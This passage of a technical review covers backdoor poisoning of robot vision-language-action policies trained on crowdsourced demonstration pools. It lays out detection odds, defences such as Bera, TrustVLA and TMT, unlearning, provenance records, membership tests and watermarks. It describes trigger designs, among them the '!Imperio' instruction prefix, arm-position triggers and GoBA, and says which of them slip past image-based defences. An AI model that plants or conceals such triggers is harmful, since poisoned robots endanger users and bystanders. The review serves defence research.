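In SmolVLA's pool of 22,900 episodes, the same 1% share would be about 230 poisoned episodes. Checking a sample of 229 episodes would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, and would take just under an hour at 15 seconds per episode. Inspection works better here because the sample would contain 2.3 poisoned episodes on average, compared with 0.3 in the small dataset.

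If three poisoned episodes were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of pool size, the same hour of work would find one only 3% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding one, the reviewer would have to check 54% of the pool, or about 12,300 episodes, which would take 51 hours.

Reviewers could also check one episode from each of the pool's 481 datasets, which would take about two hours. This would catch an attacker who uploaded five fully poisoned datasets, but could easily miss one who mixed poisoned and clean episodes.

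### What a reviewer would notice

These probabilities hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned episode they view. If the reviewer recognised only one in five, the 90% probability for the large pool would fall to 37%.

Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes are easy to recognise by eye. Each one repeats the first camera image throughout, puts the word "!Imperio" in front of the instruction and sets every action to the same arm position. The structural, numerical and physical checks that Zhao and colleagues run on AXIS recordings would still miss these episodes. Their success checker would reject them because the brick never reaches its target, but that checker only works in a simulator.

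An attacker who records real movements is harder to catch. In the poisoned episodes for the industrial arms, a common workshop object sits at the edge of the scene and the robot drops a screw during an otherwise normal run. A reviewer would probably take this for an ordinary failed attempt. Huang and colleagues used five complete demonstrations, one from each of five LIBERO tasks. They had already replayed the actions and checked that the images and actions lined up, so the demonstrations would pass format checks. In the State Backdoor attack, the only visible sign of the trigger is a slight change in the arm's starting position.

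In all these episodes, the robot does something other than its normal task. A reviewer who compares each video with its instruction could notice many of them, but might well attribute them to carelessness, because vague labels and failed attempts are common in public datasets. Deleting one episode would help a little, but a reviewer who thought it was an accident would have no reason to look for the other 229.

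### Searching for unusual episodes automatically

No one appears to have published a test of a method for finding backdoor episodes in robot-arm demonstrations before training. Bühler and Schutera leave dataset auditing and anomaly detection to future work. A survey of VLA safety by Li and colleagues describes the data supply chain as an attack surface, but its categories of training-time defences cover safer ways to train a policy, not the screening of contributed episodes.

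In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) proposed weighting each demonstration during training to detect and exclude adversarial ones. Their method targets demonstrations that make a policy perform badly. A backdoor may be harder to detect this way because it leaves normal performance intact. *IF-CPS* (2026) applies influence scores to datasets with known poisoned demonstrations, but its tasks are balancing a pendulum, landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling heating and ventilation, none of which involves a policy that follows written instructions.

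Another option is to measure how badly an existing policy predicts each new episode. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses this as a quality filter, discarding episodes with an unusually high loss under a frozen base model. The filter might catch an episode in which the arm freezes in an odd position, but it would be less likely to catch one in which the arm moves smoothly towards the wrong object. If the base model had already trained on the attacker's data, the poisoned episodes might not have an unusually high loss.

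In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a loss-based score on a simulated dataset that included deliberately corrupted demonstrations. The 60 episodes that the score ranked as most suspicious were all corrupted. The corrupted demonstrations had no trigger, so it is unclear whether the score would work as well on a backdoor.

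*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors on poisoned examples in crowdsourced text for language models. The test favoured the detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, the actual poisoned share, but most configurations found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant text, much as a well-made poisoned robot demonstration would look like an ordinary movement. Using a language model to judge the quality of each example did not solve the problem either.

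### Repairing a trained policy

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but most triggered attacks on the industrial arm still worked afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested three settings, labelled 2%, 4% and 8%, with five triggered trials each. The robot did not sort the screws correctly in any of the 15 trials, even when fine-tuning had stopped the attack.

Longer training may weaken a backdoor that survives light fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues used State Backdoor as a watermark, light fine-tuning hardly affected it, but it gradually faded as training continued.

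Pruning removes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Guo and colleagues pruned up to 10% of their models, but the attack still worked more than 90% of the time and normal performance declined. They describe fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights, whereas the original method removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

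A defender can also search for the trigger itself. For an image classifier, software can look for a small pattern that pushes every picture towards the same wrong label. A robot policy has no short list of labels, and its trigger could be a word, an object or a joint position. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which studied game-playing agents, looks for a drop in the agent's reward after a trigger. The drop was hard to recognise at the first step and became clear only after about 40 steps. Two trigger-search methods built for other kinds of model did poorly on a robot (see the table below).

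If the defender knows the trigger, repair is much easier. *TMT* describes a method that runs the same actions in two copies of a simulation, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy chooses the actions from the clean images, and a second copy of the policy learns to produce those actions for both sets of images. Success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for three attacks, and normal performance fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This preliminary test used only LIBERO. The method would suit a company that has found the trigger after an accident, but it can't find an unknown one.

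### Erasing the trigger from the camera image

Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop the attack without changing the policy. Their software uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the image belong to the task. It then searches the rest of the image for regions that attract an unusual amount of the policy's attention and alters those pixels before the policy receives the image.

With this defence, the attack worked in one of five triggered trials, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 62%. The same table shows that the robot completed its task in all five trials, which is hard to reconcile with a successful attack. Perhaps the robot dropped the screw and picked it up again, or the two counts come from different trials.

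The defence slowed the robot only a little. When it ran on a small onboard computer, the robot completed 29 work cycles in ten minutes, compared with 32 without the defence. With a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles with the defence and 31 without it. The main weakness is the assumption that the trigger is in the background. An attacker could put a sticker on the screw container or the robot, and the defence would not remove it.

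Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, present Bera, which doesn't limit its search to the background. A VLA divides each image into small patches and turns each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers. Bera works in three steps:

1. It collects tokens from successful clean episodes and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. For each token $b_j$ in a new image, it calculates

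$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

 and flags the token if $s_j$ exceeds a threshold. With a single number that is normally 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would give $s_j=9$.

2. It keeps only the flagged tokens that also attract unusually strong attention in the deeper layers of the network. The researchers had found that a trigger hardly changes attention in the early layers but draws it away from the task later on.

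3. It masks the corresponding patches and uses a separately trained decoder to fill them in from the rest of the picture. The policy then acts on the repaired image.

The researchers tested Bera on real robots with four tasks, such as grasping a can and shaking hands. The table gives averages over the four tasks for OpenVLA, with 30 trials per task and a checkerboard as the trigger.

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Normal task succeeds without the trigger |
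|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 83% |
| Trigger search (UNICORN) | 75% | 73% |
| Trigger search, then fine-tuning (BTI-DBF) | 62% | 75% |
| Random masking and reconstruction (DeDe) | 49% | 77% |
| Bera | 5% | 80% |

The robot may still fail at its task even when the attack is prevented. With a second policy, DexGraspVLA, Bera restored the correct action in 74% of triggered trials on average, compared with 34% for DeDe, the next best method.

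The test conditions were fairly easy for the defender. The checkerboard covered 10% of the image, and Bera performed somewhat worse with a red bottle cap that fitted the scene. The poisoning rate was 30%, far more than most contributors could supply, although the researchers report that Bera worked at other rates. Each demonstration pairs one image, taken before the movement, with a sequence of joint positions, so the test doesn't show how Bera would perform against a trigger that appears halfway through a task. Bera also needs clean episodes from the user's own robot and access to the policy's tokens and attention, which a user of a closed model may not have.

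A few months later, an overlapping team presented a related defence, *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which measures certainty about each image patch in the policy's internal layers. If the pattern of certainty is abnormal, the defence searches for a small region that makes the pattern normal again when masked, and fills in that region. If it finds none, it switches to a fail-safe mode instead of repairing the image.

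In simulation, the defence reduced the average loss of task success from 100% to 7% for BadVLA, and to 2% for the persistent attack from *Inject Once Survive Later*. Compressing the images or adding noise did not help against BadVLA. On a real arm, the trigger cut success to 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. The defence brought it back to 15 and 24, close to the 17 and 28 that the backdoored policy achieved without a trigger. However, both attacks require control over training, so these results give little evidence about whether the defence works against poisoned contributions.

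### Attacks that image defences miss

*TMT* tests TrustVLA against GoBA, an attack a contributor could carry out, on seven LIBERO tasks that were not used to set up the detectors. Each cell shows the share of triggered runs detected, then the share of normal runs falsely flagged.

| Attack | TrustVLA | TMT |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA: robot fails its task | 100%; 0.6% | 100%; 0.6% |
| GoBA: robot carries a different object | 18%; 51% | 83%; 9% |
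| DropVLA: gripper opens early | 0.4%; 0.4% | 74%; 0% |

GoBA is hard to detect because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. TMT monitors whether the policy's internal tokens resemble those from normal runs and whether they change from one layer to the next in the usual way. TMT raises an alarm but does not repair the image. On average, its alarm for DropVLA came almost six policy decisions after the trigger appeared, which may be too late to stop the robot from dropping a knife.

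TMT's developers ran the comparison, and TMT had an advantage because it chooses which layers to monitor after detecting the attack on a familiar task. These figures therefore do not describe a robot that first encounters the trigger on a new task. At a 9% false alarm rate, a factory robot that did 100 jobs a day would also stop needlessly about nine times.

On a real arm, TMT detected every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm. RND, a much simpler anomaly detector, did equally well there but had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs in simulation, which suggests the real-arm test was easy.

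State Backdoor avoids image defences because its trigger is the position of the arm. When Guo and colleagues reduced image quality to 50%, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, while normal performance dropped sharply. Semantic Shield, a defence that directs visual attention towards meaningful parts of the image during training, lowered the attack's success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%. Sanitising images or rebuilding visual tokens would probably fail for the same reason. A simpler precaution would be to have software check the arm's starting position before every task, but nobody seems to have tested this.

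Trigger words need their own defence. A factory could accept only instructions from a fixed list, which would keep out a word like "!Imperio", but the list could easily include "carefully", which is part of DropVLA's trigger. Bühler and Schutera also cite work in which cleaning up the instructions was not enough to stop attacks designed for VLAs.

### What knowing the contributor adds

All of these methods treat each episode or image separately. If a pool's records link every episode to its contributor, the defender can also act on all episodes from the same contributor. None of the studies above tests this safeguard against a robot backdoor, so the argument for it is mainly arithmetical.

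Limiting each contributor's share of the pool would help if a backdoor needed a large part of it. A 1% limit on SmolVLA's 22,900 episodes would still allow 229 from one account, almost exactly as many as in Bühler and Schutera's projection. A limit of 48 episodes, the size of an average dataset, would force the attacker to open five accounts, which is easy unless the pool verifies contributors' identities. If three episodes are enough, no practical limit would work. Strict limits would also discard a lot of legitimate data from the most active contributors.

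Once somebody has found a backdoor's trigger, the developer can look for the contributor who planted it by removing half of the contributors, retraining the policy, and checking whether the trigger still works. Assuming that only one of the 235 contributors in the LeRobot community pool planted the backdoor, halving the group of suspects this way would identify the account in eight rounds, while testing contributors one at a time could take more than 200. Without a known trigger, leaving out one contributor and retraining reveals little, because the policies trained with and without that contributor's data would do equally well on ordinary tests.

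A developer who doesn't know the trigger could divide the contributors into five groups, train a policy on each group's data and use the median of the five predicted actions for each joint. One dishonest contributor could corrupt only one of the five policies, so the median would stay within the range of the other four predictions. This would require running five policies at once, each trained on about a fifth of the data. The median could also be a bad action if the uncorrupted policies predicted different ways around a glass.

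Random inspection is much more effective if the pool's maintainers remove everything from a source once one of its episodes proves to be poisoned. A reviewer who checks 1% of the large pool finds only two or three of the 230 poisoned episodes on average. Deleting just those would barely weaken the backdoor, but deleting everything from the same account could remove all 230. The maintainers should first rule out an honest mistake, since a hobbyist with a stalled camera could also upload a frozen video.

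A policy already trained on the data would still need repair. In their unlearning study, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to repair such policies on a real arm. They trained policies on 130 demonstrations of placing a cup, 30 of which taught the robot to let go in the wrong place. They then tried to undo the effect of those 30 and ran each policy 20 times.

| Policy | Successes with ACT | Successes with π0.5 |
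|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Retrained without the 30 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Edited towards the correct movement | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Briefly fine-tuned on the good demonstrations | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Trained to predict the 30 badly | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Retraining was the most reliable repair, but editing was nearly as reliable and took far fewer resources. However, the edited policies still predicted the 30 removed demonstrations well enough for an auditor to tell that the policies had been trained on them. The faulty behaviour also depended on where the cup stood. The unrepaired π0.5 policy succeeded from two of the twenty starting positions, so a test that used only those two would have missed the fault.

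A backdoor would be harder to rule out, because the tester may not know the trigger. So when a developer can identify all the data from a bad source, retraining without it is safer than editing the policy, even if the edited policy passes every ordinary test.

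## Recording provenance from episode to policy

To retrain a policy without a dishonest contributor's data, a developer has to know which episodes the contributor supplied and which policies trained on them. A full provenance record would answer six questions about any episode:

- Who recorded it?
- On which robot?
- Under what terms may others use it?
- What has anyone changed since?
- Which dataset versions contain it?
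- Which policies learned from it?

The collector has to record the operator's identity and consent at the time of recording. Other people, who often have never met the collector, later change the data, create new dataset versions and train policies, so each of them has to add to the record. Haddadin and colleagues count provenance as part of a recording's quality, alongside calibration.

### Cards, PROV and Croissant

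A dataset card is a page of text for human readers. A datasheet is a more formal version, in which the publisher answers a fixed set of questions about why they made the dataset, how they collected it and who maintains it. Both contain only what the publisher wrote, which may be wrong, as with the copy of LIBERO-90 that has 40 tasks instead of 90. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira, 2026) points out that cards also describe a dataset as a whole, not the origin of each item. A card can state that 235 people and groups contributed to a pool without identifying who recorded any particular episode.

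PROV is a vocabulary for writing an item's history in a form that programs can read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013. It describes entities (such as files), activities (such as a conversion) and agents (such as people or programs). Suppose an operator records an episode and an engineer later converts it to the LeRobot format. The PROV record could contain these statements:

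| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| raw_042 wasGeneratedBy session_7 | The raw recording comes from session 7 |
| session_7 wasAssociatedWith operator_12 | Operator 12 took part in the session |
| conversion_3 used raw_042 | The conversion started from the raw recording |
| episode_42 wasGeneratedBy conversion_3 | The conversion produced the LeRobot episode |

A program can follow these links from the LeRobot episode back to the operator. But PROV cannot check whether the statements are true, so if somebody enters operator 21 by mistake, the record is still valid PROV.

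Provenance records usually sit in a separate file, which people can lose when they copy the data. Vonderhaar and colleagues put the record inside the image file instead. An embedded record can still be wrong, as in their example, where the record for a picture of two dogs in a park has the name "image_of_person". They entered the information by hand and left automation and protection against tampering to future work. They think the approach could also work for video, but in robot datasets the record would have to be preserved through every change of resolution or frame rate.

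*Croissant* (2024) introduced a common metadata format for machine-learning datasets, based on a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their content to search engines. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), every description must include a name, licence, creator and publication date. Version 1.1, from January 2026, uses PROV to describe how a dataset, file or single record came about, but does not list these provenance fields as required.

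MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, but that figure does not show how many use the provenance fields. A hosting site can generate the metadata from a dataset's card, so if the card does not list an operator, the metadata probably won't either. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates version 1.1 metadata, but the tool includes the fields on responsible use only if the user fills them in.

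Croissant can also express permitted uses, such as "non-commercial", in a form that programs can check. These terms have no effect unless somebody writes a program that reads and applies them, so MLCommons overstates what the format does when it calls it an "active enforcer" of data rules. RH20T's publisher would also have to link each licence to its scenes, because a program could not determine which licence applied to a given episode if both were listed for the whole dataset.

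### Hashes, version identifiers and signatures

A content hash proves that a file is the same as the one somebody hashed earlier. To cover a whole dataset, the publisher can hash every file, join the results into one list and hash that list:

$$h_{\text{dataset}}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,h_N)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of file $i$, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Replacing an episode changes its hash and therefore the hash of the dataset.

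A hash does not show that the original file was trustworthy. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes have hashes just as valid as those of clean episodes. A hash also does not protect against an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash, so the publisher should keep a copy of the hash somewhere else.

MLCommons strongly recommends but does not require SHA-256 hashes for datasets with version numbers, and it advises against them for files that are still changing. The first example in its specification gives two SHA-256 hashes of 32 characters each, although a real one has 64. They may be shortened placeholders, but a program that checked a downloaded file against them would always report an error.

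Version identifiers show which state of a dataset somebody used. People choose version numbers such as 1.0.1, so two different states can end up with the same number, as with TensorFlow's two layouts of BridgeData. A commit identifier is safer because Git, the change-tracking system Hugging Face uses to store datasets, calculates it from the files and the previous version. A developer who records the commit identifier can later download exactly the same files, provided that the repository still exists and nobody has erased its history. Keeping the history intact conflicts with the right to withdraw a recording, because purging an episode from it changes the identifiers of all versions since the episode was uploaded.

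To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the dataset's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly those files. That person's identity has to be verified separately, and the data may still be bad, since an attacker can sign poisoned episodes too. But signatures make it hard to upload data in another contributor's name, so a pool's maintainers could remove everything from one source with more confidence.

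### A lineage graph for one team's data

*RoboLineage* (2026) presents an open-source system, released in June, that combines several of these tools. It is for teams that repeatedly collect data, train a policy, test it and collect more. The basic unit is a rollout, a recorded attempt at a task by a person or a policy. The system follows each rollout through six stages:

1. **Rollout.** A record links the raw files and their hashes to the robot, the task definition and the way the team collected the data.
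2. **Review.** An AI model looks at selected images during and after the attempt. It notes whether the attempt succeeded, where it went wrong and how confident the model is.
3. **Admission.** Rules send the rollout to the training set, to a human reviewer, to a collection of useful failures or to the rejects. If a person overrules the decision, the system stores the change and the evidence for it.
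4. **Dataset lock.** Before training starts, the system freezes the list of admitted rollouts, together with their hashes and the conversion settings.
5. **Training run.** The new policy's record contains a hash of its weights, the hash of its dataset lock, the version of the code and the policy it started from.
6. **Release decision.** After testing, the system recommends releasing the policy, holding it back, returning to an older one or collecting more data. A person has to confirm any release.

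These records form a graph with labelled links. For example, a lock "freezes" a list of rollouts, and a policy "was trained from" a run. Corrections are added as new records, so the earlier decision stays visible. The team can follow the links from a misbehaving policy back to every episode it was trained on, or from a bad episode forward to every policy that used it.

In a sample trace, rollout 42 fails because the gripper is off-centre when it tries to grasp an object. The system keeps it out of the training set but saves it as a useful failure. A later record shows that the dataset has too few grasps from some parts of the table, and the plan for the next session is for operators to record successful ones there.

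The developers tested the review on 500 rollouts of 25 tasks with three kinds of robot. Two experts labelled every rollout and agreed on 98% of the admission decisions before resolving their disagreements. They accepted 306 rollouts and rejected 194. All the methods in the table used the same AI model. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Review method | Success or failure judged correctly | Rejected rollouts that entered training |
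|---|---|---|
| Plain vision-language model | 78.4% | 31 of 194 (16.0%) |
| The same with a fixed answer format | 82.6% | 22 of 194 (11.3%) |
| Review only after the attempt | 86.6% | 14 of 194 (7.2%) |
| Full system without the final images | 89.0% | 12 of 194 (6.2%) |
| Full system | 96.0% | 4 of 194 (2.1%) |

Because there were only four errors, the full system's true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5%. In one case, a stack of cubes looked stable, but an object slid out of place after the robot let go, and there were no images from that moment. The system also excluded 14 of the 306 good rollouts from the training set and sent 74 of the 500 rollouts to a human reviewer. With a weaker AI model running on the team's own computers, 6 of 100 rejected rollouts entered training, and about a quarter of all rollouts needed human review.

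The 2.1% measures the AI review, not the lineage graph. Nobody in the test tried to deceive the reviewer, so it does not estimate how many poisoned episodes would get through. The developers acknowledge that they have not measured what the provenance records and dataset locks contribute on their own. Someone could test this by planting a few bad episodes and timing how long teams with and without the graph take to find every affected policy.

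A separate experiment suggests that keeping the history is useful. The system planned three rounds of additional data collection for two tasks, with and without its records of earlier rounds. The final policies succeeded in 83.3% of cube-stacking trials with the records and 70.0% without them, and in 78.9% of drawer-opening trials with the records and 66.7% without them.

The structured records take up 68 kibibytes per rollout, or 0.09% of the size of the raw data, so storage is not much of an obstacle. At that size, records for all 50,622 episodes in version 3 of the LeRobot community pool would take up about 3.5 gigabytes. The AI review costs more, at $11.60 for 30 rollouts, but it reduced the operators' active work from 130 minutes to 54, not counting the initial setup. Policies trained on the system's selections did about as well as those trained on an expert's (92.7% against 93.1%).

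*RoboLineage* covers a single team's own data. The record begins when the team sets up its robot and defines the task, so the system cannot recover the missing history of an episode from a public pool. The minimum fields for rollouts, dataset locks and policies omit the licence and the operator's consent, both of which a public pool would need. The developers have not tested the system with thousands of rollouts in continuous operation or with robots at several sites.

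*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) describes a stricter check before training, for a pipeline in which an AI agent operates the robot. Training may start only after the check confirms that the dataset is complete, unmodified and backed by a record of all attempts, and that a reviewer has accepted every episode. The pipeline also tests its checking program by damaging an accepted episode, for example by deleting an object or swapping the camera views, and requiring the right check to catch each change. Pool maintainers could test their filters the same way, with reversed grippers and wrong instructions.

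### Provenance in robot simulation

A month before that system's release, Ortega, Wiest and colleagues wrote in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) that they knew of no earlier study that had integrated provenance into robot datasets. They meant formal, machine-readable provenance. DROID's raw files already identified the collector and the building, but in DROID's own format.

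The team simulated a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, driving to a goal. They varied the map, the path, the obstacles and one navigation setting to get 400 configurations, and ran each ten times. Their software recorded the history of these 4,000 runs in a PROV graph of 307,127 statements, about 77 per run. They gave every file a permanent web address and published the dataset on Zenodo, an archive whose operators promise to keep data for 20 years.

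The robot failed in 290 runs. In 80 of these, it had started too close to a wall, all in the same eight configurations. Someone who had only the outcomes would count those 80 runs as navigation failures. With the graph, a user can compare failure rates across configurations, find the eight and trace them to their starting positions. Excluding those eight configurations lowers the failure rate from 7.3% to 5.4%.

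Provenance is easy to record in a simulator because the computer already has every setting. Ortega and colleagues warn that some information on a real robot is available only at startup, and that default settings may not appear in any file. They had to write part of their own vocabulary because none had been agreed for robot data. They also think the initial work may be too much for small groups. Their dataset has no human demonstrations, so they did not have to address operators' identities or consent.

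Ortega and colleagues also argue that datasheets and Croissant are not enough on their own because they do not guarantee permanent identifiers, formal provenance or long-term storage. They cite the 2024 version of Croissant. Version 1.1 has since added PROV, which fills part of the gap, but metadata cannot keep a dataset online after its owner deletes it.

### Following one episode of a public pool

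In version 3 of the LeRobot community pool, an episode from the account "LeRobot-worldwide-hackathon" consists of a data file, such as `episode_000000.parquet`, and its videos. These files are in the dataset's folder, inside the contributor's folder. The table shows how fully a reader can answer the six questions about this episode from the pool's folders and its card, *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*.

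| Question | Published answer | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded it? | An account name | The account could belong to any number of participants |
| On which robot? | A type, such as "so100" | No identifier for the individual arm |
| Under what terms? | Apache 2.0 for the pool | Possible extra requirements, not specified |
| What has changed? | A general description of the cleaning | No list of the 16 datasets that the maintainers repaired |
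| Which versions contain it? | Folder names to search for in other versions | No list that links the versions |
| Which policies learned from it? | A general connection with SmolVLA | No list of policies and the datasets they used |

It is unclear whether SmolVLA trained on this episode, because the card describes version 3 both as building on SmolVLA's training data and as "another completely new batch". An auditor could search for the same folder in version 1 and compare the hashes of the data files. A match would show that the episode was already in version 1, but not that SmolVLA trained on it.

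Whether a later policy can be traced back to the pool depends on what its developer records. The card's sample training command selects datasets by folder name and does not specify a commit. A developer who uses this command and saves no other record will not know later which version of the pool the policy trained on.

Automatic metadata would not necessarily fill these gaps. Hugging Face's preview tool cannot open the pool because it detects training, validation and test sets with different file formats. The folder structure shown on the card has no such sets, so the tool has probably misinterpreted the layout.

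DROID's raw files can be traced to their collector, but they can be linked to the policies trained on them only at the level of the whole dataset. OpenVLA used DROID for part of its training, so a DROID operator can assume that the model probably learned from their recordings, but cannot check whether a particular one was used.

### Testing a policy for its training data

If a developer does not publish a list of training data, the owner of a dataset can try to find out from the policy itself. A membership test relies on the fact that models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on. The owner gives the policy the images and instruction from a demonstration and compares the predicted actions $\hat a_t$ with the recorded ones $a_t$:

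$$s=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat a_t-a_t\rVert_1$$

A score close to zero suggests that the demonstration was in the training data. For example, if the operator moved the gripper 2 centimetres, a prediction of 1.9 would be stronger evidence of this than a prediction of 1.5.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether it is possible to tell which data a robot policy was trained on. They fine-tuned each policy on half of the demonstrations in a LIBERO suite and kept the other half for comparison. The table shows AUC averaged over four suites. AUC is the probability that an example used in training scores higher than an unused one, and guessing would give 0.5.

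| Test | What the tester needs besides the images, instruction and predicted actions | OpenVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on one step | The recorded action | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Probability the model gives the recorded action on one step | The recorded action and the model's internal probabilities | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Average error over a demonstration | The recorded actions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Smoothness of the predicted actions over a demonstration | Nothing else | 1.00 | 0.61 |

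The error over a whole demonstration is the most useful test for a dataset owner, who has the recorded actions but usually not the model's internal probabilities. The smoothness test worked almost perfectly on OpenVLA but did only slightly better than guessing on π0-fast, so the strong result that Peng and colleagues emphasise does not hold for every policy.

Before fine-tuning, the single-step error test on OpenVLA scored 0.50 on one of the suites, so the two halves were equally easy for the model. After 1,000 training steps, it scored 0.80. This is good evidence that the test detects training rather than some other difference between the halves.

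The rate of false accusations is less certain. Peng and colleagues report how many used whole demonstrations they can identify at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But they had only 100 unused demonstrations, so a rate of 0.1% here means that none of them raised a false alarm. The true rate could still be about 3%, which is high for an accusation of unauthorised use.

Membership tests would be harder for a contributor to a public pool. Each policy in the study trained many times on only about 200 demonstrations, whereas a large pool usually gets far fewer passes. Having fewer passes also makes membership tests less effective on large language models. Peng and colleagues did not test pre-training because of its cost. The test also requires comparable recordings that the policy did not train on, which may not exist if the whole dataset is public. Another camera's view of a training episode would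 not be a fair comparison.

Changes to the data or the policy can also weaken the test. SmolVLA's developers rewrote the instructions, so a contributor who tested with the original wording might get a weaker result. Developers can also add randomness to the policy. One such method reduced the test's single-step AUC on OpenVLA to 0.72, while the robot's success rate fell only from around 70% to 67%.

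A cooperative developer could give an auditor access to the model's parameters. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes a test that uses such access for models that process images and text. The test distinguished original image-text pairs from reshuffled ones with an AUC of 0.855, even though the model had trained on all of the images and texts. A robot version might show whether a policy had trained on a recording with its original instruction or a corrected one, but the test has not been adapted to actions.

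### Watermarks in data and policies

Before publishing a dataset, its owners can also alter a small part of it so that a model trained on it will behave in a way they can recognise. They can then run a statistical test for that behaviour on any model they suspect was trained on the data. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) uses a significance level of 5% in one such test, so about one in twenty unrelated models would be flagged by chance. *Domain Watermark* (2023) reports much clearer results for image datasets, with p-values far below 0.01 for models trained on the marked data and far above 0.05 for others.

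The closest existing method for robot recordings may be *VICTOR* (2025), which marks video datasets with nearly invisible changes. In tests with two datasets and three models, it always correctly identified whether a model had trained on the marked data. However, these models recognise what happens in a video and do not control anything. The dataset's owner must also be able to query the model, which may be impossible if it runs offline, for example as a policy inside a customer's robot.

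The only watermark result for robot demonstrations in this literature seems to be Guo and colleagues' use of State Backdoor, which plants hidden misbehaviour even in policies trained with permission. A mark that changed the movement harmlessly, such as a slight curve in some approach movements, would be much easier to justify, but it would have to survive the smoothing and frame-rate changes common in merged datasets.

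Other watermarks mark the policy instead of the data:

- *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a mark that the owner can read from the commands that reach the robot, using a secret key.
- *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes one that the owner can detect in recordings of the robot's movements from a distance.
- *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one for checking whether somebody has reused or fine-tuned a published policy, but the suspected user has to give the auditor access to parts of the model.

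These marks could extend a lineage record beyond the laboratory, although they do not themselves show what a policy was trained on. If a policy's owner had published its dataset lock, finding the policy's mark in another company's robot would link that robot to the episodes in the lock. The record would still omit any demonstrations the other company added during fine-tuning.
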